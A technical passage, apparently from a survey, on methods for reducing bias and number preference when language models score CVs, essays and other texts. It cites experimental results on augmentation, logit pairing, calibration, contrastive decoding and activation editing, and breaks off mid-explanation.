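Augmentation works even if the human scores are biased against a name. Suppose human raters gave equally good CVs a 7 under name A and a 6.5 under name B, and the training data contains equal numbers of both. A model that minimises squared error learns the average score for each kind of input, so it copies the half-point gap. After augmentation, each name appears equally often with a 7 and with a 6.5, so the model learns 6.75 for both.

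But the copies preserve every proxy. If everyone with name B went to the evening college, all the CVs that mention the college have a score of 6.5, whichever name is at the top. The model can still learn to take off half a point for the college, so the raters' bias remains even though the counterfactual gap is zero.

Augmentation only provides examples from which a model might learn to ignore the name. Counterfactual logit pairing adds the goal to the training objective itself. It is the original of the equalizing penalty described among the in-training methods, and Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. For a model that returns scores, the loss could be

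L = Σ (s(x) − y)² + λ Σ |s(x, A) − s(x, B)|

where y is the human score. The first sum rewards accuracy, the second penalises the counterfactual gap, and λ sets the balance between them. In the running example, the penalty is 0.35λ.

If s is the probability-weighted mean, this penalty takes account of the order of the scale. Raising the logit of score k by a small amount changes the mean at the rate

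∂s/∂z(k) = p(k) × (k − s)

For name A, the rates are −0.22 for a 6, −0.05 for a 7 and +0.27 for an 8. To lower name A's mean, training mainly makes an 8 less likely and a 6 more likely, and it does the opposite for name B. Every score stays available, so the method avoids the main problem with blocking. A penalty on the difference between the two names' most likely tokens would have no effect here, because both are 7.

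Equal means can still hide a difference. A CV that always gets a 7 and a CV that gets a 6 or an 8 with equal probability have the same mean, but with sampled scores and a pass mark of 8, only one of them ever passes. Applying the penalty to the logit of each score separately would prevent this, at the price of a stricter constraint. (The original method doesn't face this choice, because its model produces only one logit.)

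Garg and colleagues tested the methods on a small neural network that rates how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. The original network scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. They used 35 identity terms such as these in training and reserved others for testing. In the table, "blindness" is a form of redaction that replaces each of the 35 terms with the same placeholder.

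| Method | Average gap, terms used in training | Average gap, unseen terms |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Pairing almost eliminated the gap for terms used in training, while augmentation barely reduced it. With λ = 5, both example sentences scored 0.14. Blindness also gave them equal scores, but at an unhelpful 0.61. None of the methods reduced the gap much for terms not seen in training. A CV scorer trained with pairing on fifty names might likewise still react to names outside that set.

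The network remained about as good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, but at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 it caught fewer toxic comments. Garg and colleagues found 83 comments that the original network classified correctly and the network with λ = 5 got wrong, and 20 where the reverse was true. In 27 of the 83, the identity term mattered to the meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so forcing equal scores on such a pair is a mistake, just as it would be to force equal transplant scores on a man and a woman with the same creatinine level.

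Closing the counterfactual gap also had mixed effects on the group gaps. The difference between identity terms in the share of harmless comments the network classified correctly fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the same difference for toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

This network was tiny by current standards, and there is little direct evidence on augmentation for scores. Ch'ng and Chua found only one comparable study of essay scoring, by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues in 2024. Swapping names between ethnic groups in its training essays had no apparent effect. Names are also a small part of an essay, and swapping single words would not help if a model gives lower scores to the way second-language writers build sentences.

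### New examples for English learners

BRIDGE, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, addresses this by changing the whole style of an answer. They used answers from the California Science Test, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2. They take the scientific content from a fluent speaker's answer that scored 2 and have GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of a real answer by an English learner. They then add the result to the training data as an English learner's answer with a score of 2. Few real answers by English learners scored 2, and copying those would teach the model to recognise the same handful of texts.

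A second model, the discriminator, then estimates the probability that a real student wrote each new answer. The method discards answers rated 0.6 or less, which removes texts that are too polished or otherwise artificial.

The experiment covered five questions with about 200,000 answers each. To imitate a small exam, the researchers trained on 1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 answers per question. That left between 5 and 26 high-scoring answers by English learners, so the 20 that the researchers added changed the mix considerably. They fine-tuned the scoring model, BERT (a small language model from 2018), ten times for each question, from different random starting points.

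Human markers already give English learners lower scores on average than fluent speakers. The table shows how much the model widened this gap, in points on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Question | No added answers | 20 from BRIDGE | 20 more real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0279 | 0.0079 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 0.0120 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | −0.0037 | −0.0034 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0128 | 0.0111 |
| 5 | 0.0134 | 0.0009 | 0.0122 |

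BRIDGE reduced the extra gap by 72% on question 1 and 93% on question 5, about as well as using real answers, which are hard to collect. Accuracy changed by at most a quarter of a percent. Repeating the existing answers, or having GPT-4o paraphrase them, helped little and sometimes did harm.

Filtering the rewritten answers with the discriminator helped more on some questions than on others. On question 1, the rewritten answers alone reduced the extra gap to 0.0154, and filtering them reduced it further to 0.0079. On question 5, rewriting alone produced almost all of the reduction.

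The original biases were small. Even the largest extra gap, 0.0279 of a point, is equivalent to about 3 students in 100 losing a point. The improvements were statistically significant on questions with larger original bias, such as 1 and 5, but not on question 3. On question 4, another measure comparing how often each group gets the top score got slightly worse, from 0.0156 to 0.0170.

Results also varied widely between the training runs behind these averages. On question 5, the standard deviation of the extra gap with BRIDGE was 0.0173, larger than the gap BRIDGE was meant to remove. An exam board uses one model, not the average of ten, so it would have to measure the gap in the model it had trained.

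BRIDGE assumes that content and style are separable. Wang and colleagues support this by showing that a simple classifier can distinguish answers by English learners from equally scored answers by fluent speakers, a difference they attribute to style. The assumption is reasonable for short science answers. In an essay exam, where markers also assess the use of language, the same method could train the model to overlook real weaknesses.

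### Matching essays of equal quality

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, tried to reduce bias in essay scoring by changing the training objective. They started from DeBERTa, another small language model, with a regression head that returns a score between 0 and 1. Among essays that human markers had scored above 0.8, the fine-tuned model underrated second-language writers by 0.103 more than it did native speakers.

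Their method first trains the model's internal representations without any scores as output. It works with three essays at a time. The anchor might be a native speaker's essay with a score of 0.7. The match is a second-language writer's essay within 0.02 of that score, and the mismatch is an essay by anyone whose score differs by more than 0.20. The loss is

L = max(0, d(anchor, match) − d(anchor, mismatch) + 1)

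where d is the distance between two essays in the model's internal representation. If the match is at a distance of 3 and the mismatch at 3.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the match is closer than the mismatch by at least 1. The model therefore learns to place essays of similar quality near each other, whoever wrote them. Fan and Yun also use second-language essays as anchors with native matches, which gives about 34,000 triplets in total. They then attach a new regression head and train it on the human scores.

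| Method | Gap among high-scoring essays | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Extra weight on second-language essays | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Adversarial training | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Contrastive training without matched scores | 0.081 | 0.739 |
| Matched triplets, native anchors only | 0.081 | 0.741 |
| Matched triplets, both directions | 0.062 | 0.756 |

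The full method cut the gap by 40% and made the scores more accurate. Adversarial training, which is designed to remove all information about the writer's group from the model's internal representations, also narrowed the gap considerably. But it reduced agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, probably because it removes information about writing quality along with information about the group.

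Fan and Yun's ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, suggest that the matching matters most. Allowing matches to differ by 0.05 instead of 0.02 left a gap of 0.079. A stricter limit of 0.01 left a gap of 0.068, because fewer essays had a match. Raising the required margin from 1 to 2 kept the gap at 0.064 but reduced agreement to 0.718, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers looked at 214 second-language essays that the original model had underrated and the new one scored higher. These essays averaged 21.8 words per sentence, compared with 16.2 for all second-language essays, and contained fewer grammatical errors than average. The original model had plausibly penalized long, complex sentences as if they were faulty.

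The result needs replication. It comes from three training runs on two combined collections of essays, one of which contains only essays by English learners, scored for language proficiency, so the same rescaled score may not mean the same quality in both. The method also lowered scores by about 0.03 overall, and Fan and Yun recommend recalibrating the finished scores to correct this. Because the method needs this later correction, the result is weaker evidence that scores must be fixed early.

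### Fine-tuning without a fairness goal

All these methods add something to ordinary fine-tuning. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* shows that training a model on expert human scores is not enough by itself. The July 2026 study fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, on 480 essays with human scores. The fine-tuned model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays on topics it had not seen, 1,100 by native speakers of each of eleven languages.

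The model placed 77.8% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human markers did, and was almost never wrong by two bands. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the five-point scale, the difference was 0.21 for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high.

The same offset can make a model look more accurate for the group it disfavours. Among low-band essays, the model agreed with the human markers on 66% of those by East Asian writers but 48% of those by European writers, because it placed many of the European essays in a higher band. Among high-band essays, it agreed with the markers on 86% of those by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers. An audit of overall accuracy would have missed this, since overall agreement was 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1%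 for Japanese speakers.

A shortage of training essays from the disfavoured groups doesn't explain the offset. The model underrated Korean speakers and overrated Spanish speakers relative to other essays in the same band, although the fine-tuning data contained similar numbers of essays from each group (56 and 52). Chinese speakers had the most essays, 83, and also scored below average. This counts against simply collecting more essays from each group, but it doesn't contradict BRIDGE, which adds only high-scoring answers.

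The study didn't try to reduce bias, so its results aren't evidence against any method at this stage of the pipeline. It also doesn't establish that the offset is bias, because the bands are broad and the public data lacks the finer human scores that could settle the question. An earlier study of the same essays found that another fine-tuned model, based on GPT-3.5, also overrated German speakers, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

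*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of cleaning the data first. The researchers turned table rows about real people into sentences and had models predict income, reoffending or loan default. These are yes-or-no predictions, so the results apply only loosely to numeric scores. The researchers compared prompts containing 16 examples with fine-tuning on the full training data.

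Fine-tuning on fairness-corrected data reduced three measures of group unfairness by 42% to 54% compared with the prompts, and raised accuracy by 11%. Much of the fairness gain came from the correction. On the reoffending data, GPT-4o-mini's rates of favourable predictions for two racial groups differed by 61 percentage points without examples and by 43 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Adjusting the data before fine-tuning to weaken the link between race and outcome reduced the difference to 12 points, with almost no loss of predictive quality.

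Another correction removes the parts of each feature that are associated with the person's group. On the income data, it cut the difference between men and women from 17 points to 2, but largely because the model stopped distinguishing high earners from low earners. Accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. Average recall, the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, fell from 0.79 to 0.57, where a model that gives everyone the same answer would get 0.50.

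Prompting with examples looked better in earlier studies partly because those studies used artificially balanced test data. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced to realistic test data, one measure of unfairness more than doubled. In 18 comparisons, fine-tuned language models were never significantly fairer than much simpler statistical models with fairness corrections.

### What early methods require

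In the experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning cost about $8 and took about an hour per task and method. Getting suitable data is a bigger obstacle than money. BRIDGE and the contrastive method both require labels showing which training answers come from English learners, and the contrastive method used more than 30,000 essays with human scores. Schools have such records, but an employer seldom has thousands of CVs with trustworthy scores and may not know the applicants' ethnicity.

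The evidence for fairness methods that change training also comes from BERT, DeBERTa and a small toxicity classifier, models that few people would choose today. Fan and Yun suggest testing large language models next. A company that fine-tunes a large model for fairness has to repeat the training and measurements when it moves to a new version, whereas it can keep using the same redaction tool.

A deeper problem is that the human scores may be biased. BRIDGE aims to make the model's score gap between fluent speakers and English learners equal the gap in the human markers' scores. If the markers underrated English learners by 0.2 points, a model that fully met this aim would preserve that bias.

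The contrastive method could reinforce biases in the human scores, not just preserve them, because it uses those scores to decide which essays are equally good. Suppose that markers take 0.1 off every second-language essay. An essay that deserves 0.8 then scores 0.7, and the method matches it with a native speaker's essay that really deserves 0.7. Training pulls the two together, so the model learns the markers' penalty as part of quality. Having new markers score a sample without names would help uncover such a penalty in CV ratings. It helps less with essays, because the new markers can tell from the sentences themselves that the writer grew up with another language.

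## Correcting a model's preference for certain numbers

Some methods applied during or after generation are also designed specifically for scores. Most of them correct a model's preference for certain numbers, such as GPT-3.5's tendency to score CVs in multiples of five. They change token probabilities, as the reweighting methods for text do, but are meant to improve accuracy rather than variety.

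A model can prefer one score so strongly that it rarely gives any other. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 rated the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from one star to four. In one run it gave three stars to 2,643 of them, two stars to 102 and four stars to 35. It never gave one star in more than 1.6 million ratings, although a human expert had given one star to about 1% of the articles.

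A peak like this doesn't prove number preference on its own, since most of the articles might deserve three stars. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) found better evidence by comparing datasets. They had four small open models rate machine translations between seven pairs of languages on a scale from 0 to 9. The human ratings had a different distribution for each pair, but the models' ratings had much the same distribution for most pairs, with a sharp peak around 8.

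Sato and colleagues suspected that the peak comes from alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. They tested each model before and after alignment, and the peak was mostly weaker or absent before. In the worst case, English-to-German translation, Gemma's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.33 before alignment to 0.08 after. Most models nevertheless became better raters. For example, Llama 3's correlation for Romanian-to-English rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The flatter distributions before alignment may also not indicate better rating, because a model that barely follows the instructions scatters its scores at random.

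### What happens when only the scale changes

If a model favours certain numbers, how highly it rates an answer should depend on where those numbers fall on the scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six standard tests and then rated its own answers on thirteen scales, some ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and some unusual, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers converted every score to a 0-to-100 range and used the 0-to-5 scale as the reference.

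Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores differed less on ordinary scales, but switching from 0–5 to 0–100 still moved about 11% of the scores by more than 10 points. Rounding to a whole number on the 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it hardly explains these changes. Some of them may be normal variation between runs.

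Scores were less stable on tasks that called for judgement, such as rating a piece of writing, than on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics. On average, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the judgement tasks, compared with 11.8% on the others. Scoring a CV is closer to the judgement tasks.

The scores that GPT-5-mini gave most often suggest why the odd scales caused trouble.

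| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of all scores | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini usually gave 7, which converts to 80 out of 100, instead of the maximum. As a result, 81.5% of its scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on a 0-to-100 scale. On an equally unusual scale from 1.3 to 2.04, only 12.1% of scores differed by that much. Its most common score there was 2.0, which is close to the maximum and converts to 95.

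Kim and colleagues also compared seventeen judge models, though only on the scales 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 12.7%. Larger models were generally steadier, but in the Qwen3 family the smallest of three was the steadiest. When GPT-5-mini rated English answers to open-ended requests on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, giving the instructions in Korean raised the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 28.8% to 53.8%.

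The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. One was a list of every permitted score, and the other was an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics answers on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the list cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 25.4%, and the instruction cut it to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, the reductions were smaller, from 97.1% to 93.7% with the list and to 71.6% with the instruction.

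This measures agreement with the 0-to-5 scale, on which GPT-5-mini gave itself full marks 79% of the time. An instruction to use the maximum would raise that agreement whether or not the answers deserved full marks. The instruction also doesn't help with scores in the middle of the scale, where most CVs belong. An employer can avoid the worst of the problem more easily by choosing an ordinary scale and keeping it.

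### Dividing by the model's habits

Another approach is to measure the preference and remove it from the probabilities. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced the best-known version, contextual calibration, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They replace the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and read off the model's probabilities. An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but in one example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each probability for a real review by the probability for the empty input:

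p′(y) ∝ p(y) / p₀(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of label y for the real input, and p₀(y) is its probability for the empty input. If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, the correction lowers this to 48%, which changes the predicted label. On some tasks, contextual calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

The method assumes that a model should spread its probability evenly over the scale when the input has no content. This assumption is doubtful for scores, because a CV consisting of "N/A" should get the lowest score. Dividing by the model's probabilities for that CV would make low scores less likely for every applicant.

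Asato et al. measure the preference with a question for which an even spread is the right answer. They ask the model for a random number. The method has five steps:

1. Write 100 versions of the request "Please generate a random integer between 0 and N", where N is the top of the scale, and keep the ten that the model finds most natural, meaning those with the lowest perplexity.
2. For each version, read the probability of every score token and rescale these to add up to 1. Average the results over the ten versions to get R(y), the model's probability of choosing y as its random number.
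3. Compare R with the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the N + 1 numbers the same probability: B(y) = log U(y) − log R(y).
4. When the model scores a real input, add a multiple of B to the logits z before the softmax: p̃(y) = softmax(z(y) + λB(y)).
5. Report the probability-weighted mean, s = Σ y × p̃(y).

The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, and Asato et al. choose it between 0.1 and 1 using examples with human scores. At temperature 1, step 4 is the same as

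p̃(y) ∝ p(y) / R(y)^λ

so with λ = 1 the method is contextual calibration with a different denominator.

Suppose the scale has only the scores 6, 7 and 8, and the model, when asked for a random number, picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Then B is −0.59 for a 7 and +0.51 for a 6 or an 8. With λ = 1, the correction divides the weight of "7" by three relative to "6" and "8".

A second version of the method puts the instructions for the scoring task before the request for a random number. This changed the preferences considerably, so an engineer cannot measure a model's number preferences once and reuse the result.

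### How well the correction works

Asato et al. tested both versions on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models rated how helpful chatbot answers were, how coherent summaries were, and how similar or closely related two sentences were. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, which is 1 when the model ranks everything in the same order as people and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

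| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

The version with the task instructions did best on summaries and similarity, and contextual calibration did best on helpfulness and relatedness. So the objection to the "N/A" input may be reasonable in theory, but it doesn't settle which method works better.

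Much of the improvement on similarity comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with the task version and to 0.32 with contextual calibration. The averages for the other four models are nearly equal: 0.755 without correction, 0.773 with contextual calibration and 0.776 with the task version.

The correction can also bring scores closer to human scores without improving their ranking much, which matters to an employer with a fixed pass mark. On summaries, the task version reduced the mean squared error from 2.15 to 1.02, while contextual calibration reduced it to 1.40. On relatedness, the task version reduced it from 2.86 to 1.21, but contextual calibration did better, at 0.97.

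The method failed on helpfulness scores. Most of the answers deserved high scores, and the most common human score was 4, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. These models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the method treated 3 as underused and raised its probability further. How often a model picks a number at random is only a proxy for its bias toward that number when scoring, and here the proxy led the method to correct in the wrong direction.

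The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to choose. When Asato et al. allowed λ to go up to 10, the version without task instructions improved from 0.650 to 0.706 on similarity. But on summaries, the version with task instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.314, below the result with no correction. The value that worked best on the tuning examples often wasn't the best for new ones.

Distribution calibration did slightly worse than no correction on all four tasks. For this method, Sato and colleagues sample several scores for each input and weight each sampled score y by q(y) / p(y), where q(y) is how often people give that score and p(y) is how often the model gives it. This pulls the model's overall distribution towards the human one, but it doesn't ensure that each input gets the right score. In their own translation test, it nearly removed Mistral's peak, but Mistral's correlation with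 the human ratings fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

### Subtracting a smaller model

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimates the preference with a second model. When models rated summaries from 2 to 6, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both favoured 4, and two Qwen models of different sizes both favoured 2. Models from one family seem to share their favourite numbers. A small, weak judge from the same family therefore has the preference without much of the judgement, and subtracting it should leave mostly judgement:

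log p(main) − λ log p(assistant)

This resembles DExperts, with the small model in the role of the anti-expert.

Fujinuma used 1,600 summaries of news articles and kept a tenth of the articles for tuning. The experiment used four five-point scales that differ only in their starting number. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of coherence.

| Scale | Llama 8B | Llama 8B minus 1B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B minus 3B |
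|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

The average rises from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen, though Fujinuma's text gives a smaller gain for Llama, from 0.330 to 0.352. Most of Qwen's improvement comes from the two unusual scales, and it gains almost nothing on the familiar scale of 1 to 5. Llama gets slightly worse on two of the four scales.

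The assistant model, whose outputs are subtracted from the main model's, has to be weak. When Fujinuma used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the assistant for the 14-billion-parameter one, the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale dropped from 0.468 to 0.282. The 7-billion-parameter model was too good at judging summaries, so subtracting its outputs removed correct judgement along with the preference for certain numbers.

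### Why the mean beats the most likely score

Asato et al. report the weighted mean, and a comparison of read-outs by Wang and colleagues supports this choice. When models scored chatbot answers one at a time without reasoning first, switching from the most likely score to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 84.0% to 88.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs whose most likely scores were tied. When those scores differed, the two read-outs were about equally accurate.

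A finer scale ought to reduce ties. Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, and when they rounded GPT-4o's mean to a whole number, ties fell from 16% of pairs to 3%. Ties between its most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%. Number preference is a plausible reason. A model that keeps returning to a few favourite numbers gains little from having 99 to choose from. (Llama's ties did fall, from 35% to 24%.)

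### Why the gap between two names can widen

These methods remove a bias that all inputs have in common. A bias between groups is a difference between inputs, and correcting number preference doesn't remove it. In the method of Asato et al., the reason is visible in the formula. The software adds the same λB(y) to the logit of score y under name A and under name B, so the difference

z(y, A) − z(y, B)

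is the same after the correction as before. Whatever the name did to the logits, it still does.

The gap between the mean scores can still change, however, because softmax can turn the same difference in logits into a larger or smaller difference in probabilities. If the random-number probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 in the running example are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, full correction changes name A's score probabilities from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Name B's change from 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.57, 0.21 and 0.21. The means become 7.15 and 6.64, which widens the gap from 0.35 to 0.51.

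The opposite can happen if the model avoids 7 when it picks random numbers. The table compares both cases, using the lead of the stronger CV, C, to measure how much quality counts.

| Random 6, 7 and 8 | Gap between names | Lead of CV C | Gap as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.35 | 0.45 | 78% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 89% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 70% |

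When the correction takes probability away from 7, more of it ends up on 6 and 8, the scores on which the names differ most. This increases both the effect of the name and the advantage of the strong CV, which the model's habit of answering "7" had partly hidden. In this example, the effect of the name increases more.

The effect is larger for an employer who uses the most likely score. Before the correction, both names get a 7. After it, name A gets an 8 and name B a 6. The correction worked as intended, but it put two otherwise identical applicants two points apart.

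Contrastive decoding is a partial exception, because the assistant model is given the same CV and its scores may also depend on the name. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the assistant gives scores of 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under name A. If it gives the same probabilities under name B, the gap grows to 0.44. If it shares the main model's bias and gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 under name B, the subtraction cancels some of the bias and the gap shrinks to 0.27. An assistant with the opposite bias would widen the gap. Fujinuma's experiment doesn't show which case is typical, because it measured agreement with human ratings of summaries and didn't compare groups of people. The results of Asato et al. have the same limitation, so an employer who adopts either method for its accuracy should measure the counterfactual gap again.

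### Which services still reveal the probabilities

Most of these corrections need the probabilities of the score tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, and Asato et al. and Fujinuma both used such models. If the score is a single token, software can apply the correction and compute the mean from these probabilities afterwards, without controlling decoding.

Commercial services are less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither custom temperatures nor log probabilities, the form in which OpenAI's interface returns token probabilities. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* said that developers could request log probabilities from the GPT-6 family only with reasoning switched off, which is possible for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

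Even when a model supports log probabilities, the feature may not work fully. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several earlier models returned the probability of the chosen token but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. The probability of one score isn't enough to compute a weighted mean.

An employer who wants probabilities from these models therefore has to give up reasoning. Combining probabilities with reasoning would help less than it seems, because reasoning concentrates the probability on one score. If a model gives 7 a probability of 99% after reasoning and splits the rest evenly between 6 and 8, the full correction in the running example only lowers the probability of 7 to 97%. A method would have to act earlier in the answer to correct a preference that shaped the reasoning.

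Sampling can replace the missing probabilities, but it takes many runs. The scores for name A in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.70, so an average of 25 runs will typically be within about 0.14 of the true mean. Sato and colleagues designed their version of distribution calibration to use sampling so that it would work with closed models, and they used 1,000 samples to estimate how often the model gives each score.

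Varying the prompt makes the samples more informative. In the study of journal articles, prompts with the same meaning but different wording produced scores whose correlation with the expert's ratings ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. The best wording differed between models, but averaging over several wordings worked well for all six models tested. Allowing fractional scores also helped Gemma 3, which then used 14 or more different values with some prompts instead of two or three.

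Reweighting probabilities can raise the logit of even a very unlikely score, but reweighting samples can't produce a score that never appears in them. Gemma 3 never gave one star in its samples, so no weighting of its answers could have produced a one-star rating. Averaging them might still have ranked the weakest articles last, but with a score of at least two stars.

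## Removing the group signal while the model runs

Correcting a model's preference for certain numbers doesn't remove the effect of a name. To close the gap between the scores two names receive, a method has to act on what differs between them. Engineers can do this at inference by editing the model's internal representation of the CV or by combining its results for several versions of the same CV. Both take more work than telling the model not to discriminate. The best reason to do that work is that such instructions perform badly in realistic hiring settings.

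### Instructions that fail in realistic hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real CVs of IT workers and asked whether to interview each applicant, yes or no. They changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One explicitly ruled out both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups.

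With a short, generic prompt, the interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer would write by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, copied from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Gaps reached 12 points, and 15 with particular instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

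The gaps always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's careers page has passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference, so they probably don't explain the direction. The size of the gaps was harder to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered immediately and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. Adding the top-10% rule brought the gap back even when the models reasoned first.

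Instructions can fail for numeric scores too. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 Japanese-format CVs from 1 to 10 under twelve female and twelve male names. The overall score was 0.16 points higher on average with female names. Telling the models to disregard name and gender left a gap of 0.14, which was not a statistically significant reduction. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

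An instruction can also shift everyone's results. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models 65 yes-or-no questions about people, with race and gender stated in some versions and absent from another. The version without them shows how the model answers when it doesn't know either. When race and gender were stated, GPT-4.1's answers were an average of 3.85 log-odds away from this blind answer. Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the distance to 4.64, and asking what it would have answered without knowing them increased it to 9.24. The instructions partly shrank the average differences between groups, but an employer with a fixed pass mark also cares where the scores end up.

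Deleting the details would avoid this problem but leave proxies in place. Karvonen and Marks tested one proxy by removing the names and adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White with broadly similar academic standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models again favoured the applicants whose college suggested they were Black.

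### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks's remedy acts inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. For example, moving the activations along one direction makes later layers process a text as more male or more female. Karvonen and Marks use affine concept editing, which finds the direction for a characteristic and moves all activations to the same neutral point along it.

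An engineer does the first three steps in advance, separately for each layer and characteristic:

1. Run the model on texts about people from each of two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation σ, so that entries with a naturally wide range don't dominate. This is called whitening. Then scale the result to length 1:

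   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / ‖d‖

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

   m = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. Whenever the model reads a new text, shift each list of activations v:

   v′ = v − (v · u − m) u

The product v · u measures how far v lies along the direction u. Since u has length 1, v′ · u equals m for every text, whatever name it contains. The software neutralises race and gender together by subtracting a correction for each.

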